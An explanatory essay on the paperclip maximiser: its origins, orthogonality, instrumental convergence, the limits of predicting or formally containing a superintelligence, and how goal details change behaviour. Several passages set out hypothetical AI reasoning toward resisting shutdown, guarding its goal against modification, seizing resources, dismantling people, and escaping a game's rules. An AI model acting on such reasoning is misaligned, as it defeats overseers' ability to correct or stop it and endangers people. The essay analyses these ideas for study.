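# Can humans predict a paperclip maximiser, and what do ideal utility maximisers tell us about real AI systems?

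## What is a paperclip maximiser, and what was it invented to show?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, it becomes powerful enough to turn the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued over it since 2003, mostly in debates about the dangers of machines far more capable than any person. It is very simple to describe, but it is also very clever and nothing like a human being. This makes it a test case for how much a person can know in advance about what a smarter agent will do, and for whether conclusions about such an ideal agent hold for the AI systems that people build.

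### How the imagined machine chooses

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most actions have more than one possible outcome, so the standard way to score an action is by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A *utility maximiser* is an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A paperclip maximiser is a utility maximiser whose utility is the number of paperclips that exist.

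Suppose a paperclip maximiser has to choose between two factory plans. Plan A yields 100 paperclips for certain. Plan B has a 10% chance of yielding 2,000 and otherwise yields none.

- Plan A: 1 × 100 = 100
- Plan B: 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 200

Suppose a paperclip maximiser must choose between plan A, which makes 100 paperclips for certain, and plan B, which has a one-in-ten chance of making 2,000 and otherwise makes none. It takes plan B, which makes 200 on average, and would take it again after ending up with nothing. A person who needed a hundred paperclips by tomorrow would sensibly take plan A. The maximiser chooses differently because its utility function values the two-thousandth paperclip exactly as much as the first. If its utility were instead the square root of the number of paperclips, plan A would score 10 and plan B about 4.5, so it would take plan A. Knowing that the machine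 likes paperclips is therefore not enough to predict its choice.

The entry *Paperclip maximizer* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, makes utility proportional to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts, so 100 paperclips lasting ten years have more utility than 200 lasting four. The duration rarely matters to the arguments.

An ideal maximiser weighs every action available to it, which no physical machine could do. A *bounded agent*, human or artificial, has limited time, memory and computation. A bounded paperclip maximiser with time to study three factory designs out of a million will pick the best of the three, which may be much worse than the best of the million. The LessWrong entry's definition covers bounded agents because it requires only that, of any two actions the agent has evaluated, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more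 paperclips, and that expectation can be wrong.

### Where the example came from

The idea predates the paperclip example. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself more powerful computers.

In March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, mentioned in passing on the Extropians mailing list an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Nobody seems to have found an earlier use of the example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a fuller version in a conference paper that summer. Conference papers take months to appear, so we can't tell from the dates who thought of it first. Yudkowsky has claimed the idea, and in 2023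 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message of his about it. The LessWrong entry on the subject has credited first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky. The credit matters because the two men meant rather different things by the example.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first uses paperclips to illustrate how alien a machine's motives might be. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have "something completely arbitrary" as its only goal, such as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In a later example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing" a superintelligence's goal system, and the machine converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip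 factories. Bostrom has stressed that he does not expect this particular scenario to happen. He uses it to show the danger of building superintelligent machines without knowing how to make them safe.

Yudkowsky has since explained that, in his version, the makers want something quite different from paperclips and lose control of what their machine comes to value. It ends up with a goal that looks random to humans, and the most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making tiny molecules in the shape of paperclips. They are tiny because, if every object of the right shape scores one point, smaller objects mean more points from the same matter. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on a sister site of LessWrong, therefore replaces the paperclips with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles".

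### The misunderstood order

Neither author wrote the popular version, in which somebody asks a machine for paperclips and it takes the request too literally. Bostrom's two passages contain no request for the machine to misread. One gives the machine an arbitrary goal without saying where it came from, and in the other the programmers put the wrong goal in. *Let's make paperclips!*, a blog essay by the computer scientist Arun, describes the example as being about "poorly specified" AI, which fairly summarises the programmers' mistake. A reader would be wrong to conclude from this that the machine failed to understand what people wanted and that clearer wording would have saved them.

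In Yudkowsky's version, clearer wording would not help, because the machine's goal was never what its makers wanted or asked for. AI safety researchers call it an *outer alignment failure* when the makers specify the wrong goal, and an *inner alignment failure* when the process that produces the machine leaves it with a different goal from the one they specified. According to the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky has said he intended the inner kind from the start.

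His early messages do not clearly support this. In one from February 2004, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) remarked that anyone who wants something besides paperclips should not build a paperclip optimiser. That fits a machine deliberately built to make paperclips at least as well as one that ended up with a goal its builders did not intend. He may have had the squiggle version in mind all along, but the surviving evidence for that is mostly his own later account.

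In a preface added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says he never argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. His concern was what it would take to make the machine pursue them.

### Three uses of one example

Writers have used the paperclip maximiser for three distinct purposes: to show that intelligence and goals can vary independently, to show that pursuing a harmless goal can require harmful means, and to provide an example of an agent simple enough for people to work out what it would do.

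In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the term *orthogonality thesis* for the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles", and the name treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which a mind could sit more or less anywhere. There are some exceptions, since a very simple mind could hardly hold a very complicated goal.

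The most helpful argument for this comes from *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (Harris and Yudkowsky, 2018), the transcript of a podcast with the writer Sam Harris. Yudkowsky asks listeners to imagine a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. Humanity would get very good at making paperclips. It would also keep harvesting food and doing science, since both lead to more paperclips, and a larger civilisation offered the same deal would prepare defences against hostile aliens. None of this requires valuing paperclips for their own sake.

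The people in this story want the payment, which is an ordinary human motive. The thesis also requires that an agent could want paperclips for their own sake without being any less competent. Yudkowsky supports this by reducing the agent to two questions of fact: how many paperclips would a given policy lead to, and which policy would lead to a very large number? A system that keeps answering these questions and acts on the answers is a paperclip maximiser. It never has to ask what it *ought* to do, so its intelligence doesn't need to supply a better goal.

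The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and some objections to it are about what is likely. According to Harris, the physicist David Deutsch thinks of future AIs as something like our descendants, whose values will grow out of ours, and thinks people would have to be remarkably stupid to build a superintelligence without enough care for its safety. He could be right without refuting the thesis. Saying that an advanced AI is good *by definition* is a different objection. Yudkowsky replies that a definition has no effect on the machine. If it turns out not to be nice, we can refuse to call it intelligent, but it will still do whatever it does.

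Yudkowsky also grants that some agents, including humans, would report different values as they became smarter, an exception that defenders of the thesis sometimes overlook. He doubts that Harris's example of a brilliant psychopath would persuade a sceptic, who may well suspect that the psychopath has a brain defect that a pill could correct. In a blog reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) accepted the modest claim that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

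Minsky's machine better illustrates how a harmless goal can lead to harmful means. A proof in pure mathematics hurts nobody, but the machine could cause harm, without any malice, through what it uses to produce the proof. *Instrumental convergence* is the separate claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The orthogonality thesis does not imply this claim. If minds could have any goal at all, but most goals called for nothing dangerous, the world would be fairly safe.

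The maximiser is useful for reasoning mainly because it has a single, known goal. Bostrom observed in 2003 that humans have competing drives and ideals that change with their state, so it is often unclear what a person's top goal is, or whether they have one. Anyone who knows the odds can work out whether the maximiser would choose 100 certain paperclips or a gamble on 2,000, without knowing how the machine works inside. People disagree about whether capable agents in general must behave like this, and none of the three uses settles the question.

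### Would a truly intelligent machine not notice?

Many people who hear about the paperclip maximiser feel that nothing so clever could be so stupid. Richard Loosemore turned this feeling into an argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He doesn't mention paperclips, and mainly argues against two similar stories. In one, a machine programmed to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In the other, a machine trained to recognise happiness from smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Bill Hibbard had already complained in 2006 that this second machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

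Loosemore argues that a superintelligent system would know that its own reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts have unclear edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is such a failure, a design error that has set it against their intentions. The disaster goes ahead only if the machine answers "I don't care". But a machine that says this treats its conclusion as beyond correction while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. Loosemore calls that a contradiction, and he expects an intelligent system to detect it and redesign itself to be safe.

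The usual reply is that a machine can notice something without it affecting the machine's goals. Yudkowsky gave an early version of this reply in his 2004 message. Another member of the list, Keith Henson, had suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might move on to plastic ones, then to report covers, and eventually give up on holding paper together and make magnetic storage instead. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

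The reply works because doubt about one's beliefs is different from doubt about one's goal. A paperclip maximiser can be as humble about its beliefs as Loosemore likes. It can recheck its estimate of how many paperclips a plan will produce, and listen to its programmers in case they have spotted a mistake. It can also believe them completely when they say they never wanted all these paperclips, but this fact about the programmers changes its choice only if it changes the expected number of paperclips. For the same reason, the machine would not redesign itself to care about their intentions unless it expected that to produce more paperclips.

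Loosemore has a stronger case with the happiness machine, whose goal at least resembles something its makers wanted. If its goal were to do what they meant, learning that they hated the plan would stop it. He suggests adding code that compares the machine's motives with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do so best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would do the rewiring first. It would not if the check actually limited its actions, but it might if the check were only one more quantity to maximise. Either way, somebody has to build the right check into the machine, because making it intelligent does not provide one.

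The reply does not address another point in Loosemore's paper, that all these stories assume a particular design, with goals written as explicit statements and machinery that maximises expected utility. When he wrote, nobody had built a machine of that kind with anything close to general human ability. The only general intelligences were people, and he argues that human minds work by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so context matters and no single goal statement controls everything. Such a mind may have no one place to store a goal as simple as "more paperclips". If the AI systems people build turn out to be more like this, a paperclip maximiser would still be possible, but reasoning about one would be a less reliable guide to those systems.

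## Can a person predict the actions of an agent smarter than any person?

Anyone who knows that a machine's goal is to get paperclips still has to work out how it will get them, and if the machine is smarter than any person, it will be better at working that out. The worry that people therefore cannot predict its actions goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who first met the problem when writing fiction. He wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author can say that a character has had a brilliant idea, but cannot write down an idea better than any the author can think of. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia whose pages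 on AI are largely Yudkowsky's work, opens with Vinge's account of the rejection.

Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that our models of the future will stop working once technology produces minds greater than human ones, and that science-fiction writers could already feel "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is roughly a human mind running much faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which differs in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A person trying to predict a weakly superhuman mind mainly lacks time, since they could eventually have the same thoughts. Extra time might not help at all in predicting a strongly superhuman one.

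Vinge's essay supports the wall mostly with analogies. The argument people now attach to his name is tighter, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you could predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, so they had to give up knowing its moves in advance.

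### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented this reasoning as an impossibility proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even someone who knows its final goals. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

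1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. The supposition must be false.

"As smart as" is a vague phrase, but it is fairly exact for a paperclip maximiser, because for that machine being smart just means being good at getting paperclips. If an engineer always knew what the machine would do next and had the same factories and tools, she could do the same things herself and end up with as many paperclips. So if the machine would end up with more paperclips than any engineer who started from the same point, no engineer can always predict what it will do next.

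The proof refutes only perfect prediction. It leaves open how many of the machine's actions will be surprising and whether the surprising ones will matter. A chess player in check may have only one legal move, which a beginner can predict, and many other moves are obvious recaptures. A person can also be good at predicting a much stronger player and still be much weaker. Somebody who matched Deep Blue on nine moves out of ten and chose the tenth unaided could still lose nearly every game, because one bad move is often enough to lose. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible. He thinks its accuracy is limited, especially for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain, but his proof does not establish where the limit lies.

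There is a second gap, between steps 2 and 3. If the engineer has her own copy of the machine's program, she can run it on the same inputs and predict the machine's answer without becoming any cleverer. The Arbital entry on Vinge's principle closes this gap by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader of the entry objected that a person could, technically, carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand on paper, so perhaps the computer is merely faster than us and not better at chess. The same reader admitted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, which I think most people would regard as decisive, because a prediction has to come before the event.

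Running a copy of the agent is still a practical way to predict what it will do, and it works best when the copy sees everything the original will see. A chess position is much easier to duplicate than a city full of people, and a copy in a test room may act differently from the original because it has different things to react to. If the engineer releases the copy into the city too, she has a second agent acting there and still no forecast of what the original will do.

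### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

A person who cannot predict a smarter agent's actions may still be able to predict their outcome. In the 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises*, which Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*, which means being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take but confident of the result it will reach.

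Chess ratings put numbers on it. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 800 points this is 1/(1 + 10²), or 1/101, which is about 1%. Even if the weaker player earned all of that from draws, there would be only about two draws in a hundred games, so the stronger player should win at least 98. (Players that far apart seldom meet in serious games, so the exact figure deserves less trust than the general picture.) Someone who has never seen a chessboard can make this forecast from the two ratings. Now suppose that a good player has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves. The chance of guessing forty in a row, if the guesses are independent, is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or roughly one in a trillion.

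A forecast of a game's result doesn't have to be derived from forecasts of the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. On any single turn, you assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's moves as to Deep Blue's, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

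A surprising move should change your expectations differently depending on which player makes it. Say you thought move *x* was the best on the board, and Deep Blue plays *z*, which you had thought unlikely. Deep Blue scored *z* above every other move, including *x*. Perhaps *x* was worse than you thought, but for *z* to beat every alternative, it was probably a good deal better than you thought. You should now expect to lose sooner. When RandomBlue plays *z*, it has randomly drawn a move that you had good reason to think poor, so your prospects improve. Your list of probabilities left out your knowledge that Deep Blue selects its moves for their tendency to win. With unlimited computing power, you could have worked out the moves themselves, and your predictions would have left out nothing you knew about Deep Blue's play.

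Such a forecast depends on good evidence that the agent is competent. Deep Blue had a record of beating strong players. Without such a record, a strange move may just be a mistake, and even superhuman Go programs have lost to weak opponents by playing moves that looked bad and were bad. The forecast also covers only what the agent is trying to control. You can know that Deep Blue will win without knowing which pieces will be left on the board, because Deep Blue isn't trying to control that. Yampolskiy raises this kind of concern about safety, arguing that there are endless routes to any given goal and that most of them have side effects nobody would want.

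Designers of intelligent machines face the same uncertainty about what they build. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine a box containing a complicated contraption that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A person with the full plans might still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing its path is too much work. Deep Blue's programmers also had the full plans and couldn't work out its moves in their heads, but their knowledge of how it searched ahead and scored positions gave them good grounds for believing that it would try to win.

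Soares and Fallenstein, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), wanted to know how a machine could have similar grounds for trusting a smarter successor that it had designed. The machine can't work out everything the successor would do, since it would then already be as smart. It has to reason about the design in general terms, which they call *Vingean reflection*. In formal logic, it can't simply argue that its own reasoning is sound and that a successor that reasons the same way must therefore be sound too, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein had partial solutions for simple models but no general one. It is easier for us to be confident in Deep Blue because we can settle for a good track record, whereas they wanted something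 close to proof before the successor had done anything.

### Options the observer never thought of

An observer of a chess game can list every legal move, including the one Deep Blue will make, but no such list exists outside a game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if a human mind cannot cover all of its possible strategies. In the strong form, the agent uses facts we don't know in plans that we would not recognise as good even if we saw them. For example, people in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood running river water over its surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works. They would still have noticed that the house was cold, so people can check the result of a plan even when they can't understand the plan.

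Noughts and crosses is at the other extreme. People who know the basic strategy can already play it perfectly, so no intelligence can do better than draw against them. Arbital also warns against treating any game as closed. If the program could adjust its own transistors to act as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, it would have had options outside the rules.

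The radio example has a real precedent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator circuit. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm was not smarter than the researchers, but it searched physical arrangements that a human engineer would have had no reason to consider, and it had no information that an oscillator was supposed to make its own signal.

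So an agent can surprise people by being different from them, even if it is no more capable. This counts against Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. It also makes a surprising action poor evidence of superior intelligence unless there is a separate reason to think the action will succeed.

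Yampolskiy repeats arguments from Arbital on both sides of how much room the real world leaves for such surprises. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, even though they had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know all the rules. Human psychology seems especially likely to have undiscovered weaknesses, because it is complicated and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising. On the other side, chemists understand their field well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of alien civilisations is also weak evidence against some surprises, such as faster-than-light travel, which would make that absence even harder to explain. There seems to be less room for surprise in chemistry than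 in persuasion, and an agent can choose which to rely on.

### What computability theory rules out

Another argument for unpredictability comes from the limits of computation and applies however clever the machine is. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Determining this is called the *halting problem*. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any question about what programs do, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to the question of whether a program will harm people.

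Suppose that somebody has written a checker that always answers this question correctly, in a finite time, for any program and any input. Take any program *T* with input *I*, and write a new program around it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

*T* runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone, and HaltHarm reaches its second line only if *T* stops. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops on *I*. Since *T* can be any program and *I* any input, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

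This result is about all programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues need extra assumptions to apply it to a superintelligence. They assume that the machine can run any program, that its input is as complicated as the state of the world, and that it has some means of harming people. They conclude that no single algorithm can guarantee containment, which they define as stopping the machine when it is going to do harm and letting it run otherwise. The Max Planck Society publicised the work under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim.

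The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends. Anyone can predict what this program will do. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out a method that works for *every* program, and we are usually interested in a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

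Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that engineers verify some programs, but argue that the available techniques work only for restricted classes, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER replies that such a machine would not need to run arbitrary programs, and that its makers could design it not to. People can also run arbitrary programs, by carrying out the steps with pencil and paper, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

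CSER has the stronger argument about the theorem. A checker can also get round the theorem simply by approving only the programs it proves harmless and refusing all others. No theorem forbids such a checker, which will refuse some harmless programs, perhaps most of them, but will never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions but describe them as having some positive rate of error. With this kind of checker, the errors can all be refusals of harmless programs.

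The same point weakens Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. A chess program can test each move against the rules before it plays. Its programmers then know that it will never make an illegal move, although they don't know which legal move it will make. They need a guarantee that covers all of its possible actions, and they can have one without predicting any of them. However, "harm" is far harder to define than an illegal chess move, and CSER agrees that complex programs that are predictable in principle may be thoroughly unpredictable in practice.

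### The case that much can be forecast

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's opaque wall, and thirteen did, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them was Bostrom. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length, he doubted that a world shaped by superintelligence would be unpredictable. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if there were several competing agents, economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour. He also argued that since the first superintelligence would have great power to reshape the world to fit its values, one could forecast the outcome by asking what values its creators were likely to have. That would leave a fairly small number of possible futures, each with matter arranged to contain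 as much as possible of whatever the creators valued.

Bostrom's last prediction depends on the creators giving the machine the values they intended, and the paperclip maximiser is a story about what happens when they fail. The machine may then still arrange matter to suit its goal, but people could not learn that goal by studying its creators.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that no useful predictions were possible. He proposed to start by using the laws of physics to rule things out. This approach is modest, but it works against an opponent of any intelligence, because a smarter agent is bound by the same physics. People can also sometimes forecast a system's broad behaviour when they can't predict its details. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple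 rules. They found that a simpler automaton could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some automata whose exact patterns can only be found by running every step. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would have large-scale regularities of this sort, and unlike a cellular automaton, it might try to outwit the people predicting it.

In his reply to the commentators, Vinge separated the strong claim, that superhuman minds would be unknowable, from a milder one, that progress in their world would be less understandable than progress in the past. He still favoured the strong claim by intuition, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's argument that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms. Ten years later he told David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he still leaned more than most people towards the view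 that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and compared us to a goldfish trying to understand an interview.

Animals that understand nothing about us can still predict us in some ways. In the open email discussion that followed the 1998 comments (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, which is sensible because some humans try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive by living with us. Their instincts are a crude model of human behaviour that is right about the few things that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of what far greater minds would do. But such instincts can fail when humans do something outside the animal's experience, such as putting down poison bait for cockroaches.

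Vinge himself once suggested that any goal humans could state, and whose success they could objectively measure, might be achievable in the world beyond his wall. He thought Nielsen had found good exceptions, goals that are clear and still impossible, but making a very large number of paperclips is not one of them.

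## What does knowing the goal let a person predict?

Someone who knows that a capable machine's goal is to make paperclips can expect it to end up with a lot of them, but because of Vingean uncertainty may still have no idea what it will do next. They may also be able to predict some of the means it will use, because it would need certain things under almost any plan.

Bostrom listed three ways to predict a superintelligence. If its designers were competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain into software, it may have inherited that person's motives. Even if nobody knows its goal in any detail, people can use instrumental convergence to predict its behaviour, by working out which means would serve almost any goal. He thought this third method was more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

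### The standard forecast

Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, acquire resources, avoid harm and protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. A paperclip maximiser likewise doesn't need greed or a fear of death to behave in these ways, so we have to predict each behaviour by working out whether it would lead to more paperclips.

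Suppose that a tonne of steel makes a million paperclips, and that the machine could make a thousand paperclips with the time and energy it needs to get another tonne. It gets the steel because that leads to more paperclips. It makes the same comparison for each further tonne, and since the billionth paperclip counts as much as the first, it stops only when getting a tonne would use time and energy that could make more paperclips than the steel would. Bostrom expects an advanced machine to need far less time and energy to get materials. Once it can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch could eventually bring in a large part of the reachable universe.

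The machine has a similar reason to avoid shutdown. If it expects to make ten million more paperclips if left running and none if switched off, then lowering the chance of shutdown by one percentage point is worth 100,000 paperclips to it, even if it doesn't value its own existence. The machine would have little reason to mind being switched off if an identical copy were ready to take over, which is why Bostrom thinks that for software the survival of the goal matters more than the survival of any particular machine.

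Suppose the machine's makers offer to change its goal to staples. The machine has to judge the offer by its current utility function. A staple maximiser would make hardly any paperclips, so the offer scores badly, however many staples it would make. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as when other agents can inspect the machine's goals and will trade only with a machine that values keeping promises for its own sake. The machine might then get more paperclips by adopting that value.

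The forecast is weaker for intelligence and technology, because acquiring them uses resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A machine with access to reliable expert advice may also have little reason to become more intelligent. Even resources can be not worth seeking, if they are too hard to collect or equally powerful rivals have already taken them. When the forecast does hold, it covers only what the machine will seek, and Bostrom says the specific actions may remain unpredictable.

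### Friendly plans

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* warns against adding to this forecast that the machine will find it worthwhile to keep humans around, as many people would like to. The machine is looking for the plan that produces the most paperclips. People can easily think of a friendly plan that produces some and treat that as a reason for the machine to follow it, but the machine will keep looking for a plan that produces more.

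One popular argument that the machine would trade with people uses David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose the people in a valley would supply a million paperclips a year in return for goods the machine can easily make. Trading with them is better for the machine than leaving them alone. But if it could replace the people and their farms with machinery that makes a billion paperclips a year, trade would no longer be its best option. Ricardo compared trading with not trading, and did not consider that one party might take the other apart for materials.

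Another argument is that humans have varied experience and might make useful suggestions. Arbital replies that the machine could store the information in their brains and simulate a much wider variety of agents. To avoid fooling oneself, Arbital suggests first estimating how many paperclips the machine could get by converting every galaxy within reach, then asking how the friendly plan could produce more. Many biologists made a similar mistake before the 1960s. They argued that natural selection would lead animals to limit their breeding for the good of the environment, a pleasant result that selection had no tendency to produce.

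I think the warning is right, but it applies equally to unfriendly plans. We can predict that the machine will take the valley apart only if no other plan open to it yields more paperclips. If people could and would switch it off as soon as it touched the first farm, trade might be its best plan until that changed. In Arbital's examples, the machine is assumed to be strong enough to win, but we can't tell how strong a machine is from its goal alone.

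### What the name of the goal leaves out

Two machines that both fit the name "paperclip maximiser" can behave in opposite ways, because the name doesn't completely describe a goal. Imagine a factory that will run for ten years and starts with one unit of capacity. Each year the machine in charge can either make one paperclip per unit of capacity, or make none and double the capacity.

Any doubling should come before any production, because it only helps the production that follows it. If the machine doubles for *k* years and then produces for the remaining 10 − *k*, it makes

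(10 − *k*) × 2^*k*

paperclips. That is 10 if it never doubles, 384 if it doubles for seven years, and 512 if it doubles for either eight or nine. So the best plans involve eight or nine years without a single paperclip.

This assumes that the machine values a paperclip made in year ten as much as one made in year one. Suppose instead that it *discounts* the future, valuing each year's paperclips at a fraction *d* of the previous year's. To double its capacity, the machine gives up one paperclip now for every unit it has. In return, it gains a new unit for each existing one, which can produce from next year onwards. If a new unit makes a paperclip every year, its output is worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, which adds up to at most *d*/(1 − *d*), even if the factory runs for ever. When *d* is less than one half, this sum is less than 1, so doubling is never worthwhile and the machine starts production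 at once.

| Value of a paperclip compared with one made a year earlier | Years spent doubling | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 or 9 | 512 |
| 90% | 8 | 512 |
| 60% | 7 | 384 |
| 51% | 5 | 160 |
| 49% | 0 | 10 |

Even a machine that values a paperclip 40% less for each year of delay spends most of the decade expanding. Its behaviour changes abruptly when a year's delay reduces a paperclip's value to about one half. If the factory could triple its capacity each year instead, the change would come at one third, so a machine that can grow fast enough will expand even if it is very impatient.

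The decision to expand depends on the delay between spending resources on an expansion and benefiting from it. Bostrom considers whether an agent that discounts the future steeply would eventually stop sending out space probes, and concludes that it would not. A probe launched 100 million years from now would bring in resources that are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but the resources needed to launch it then are also worth almost nothing today.

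Limiting the number of paperclips may not stop the expansion either. In another of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still be slightly unsure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks repeatedly. Each check raises its confidence less than the one before. But if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, and no other action would score higher, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks.

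The word "paperclip" also leaves choices open. A machine that counts every paperclip ever made could repeatedly bend and straighten one piece of wire, so it would mainly need energy. A machine that counts the paperclips in existence at some final date would need metal. The LessWrong definition, which also counts how long each paperclip lasts, would give the machine a reason to guard its stock. The definition may stop making sense as the machine learns more physics. Bostrom notes that an agent whose basic picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into the new terms. Two translations could give the same answer for every paperclip anyone has ever seen but different answers for a molecule of the same shape.

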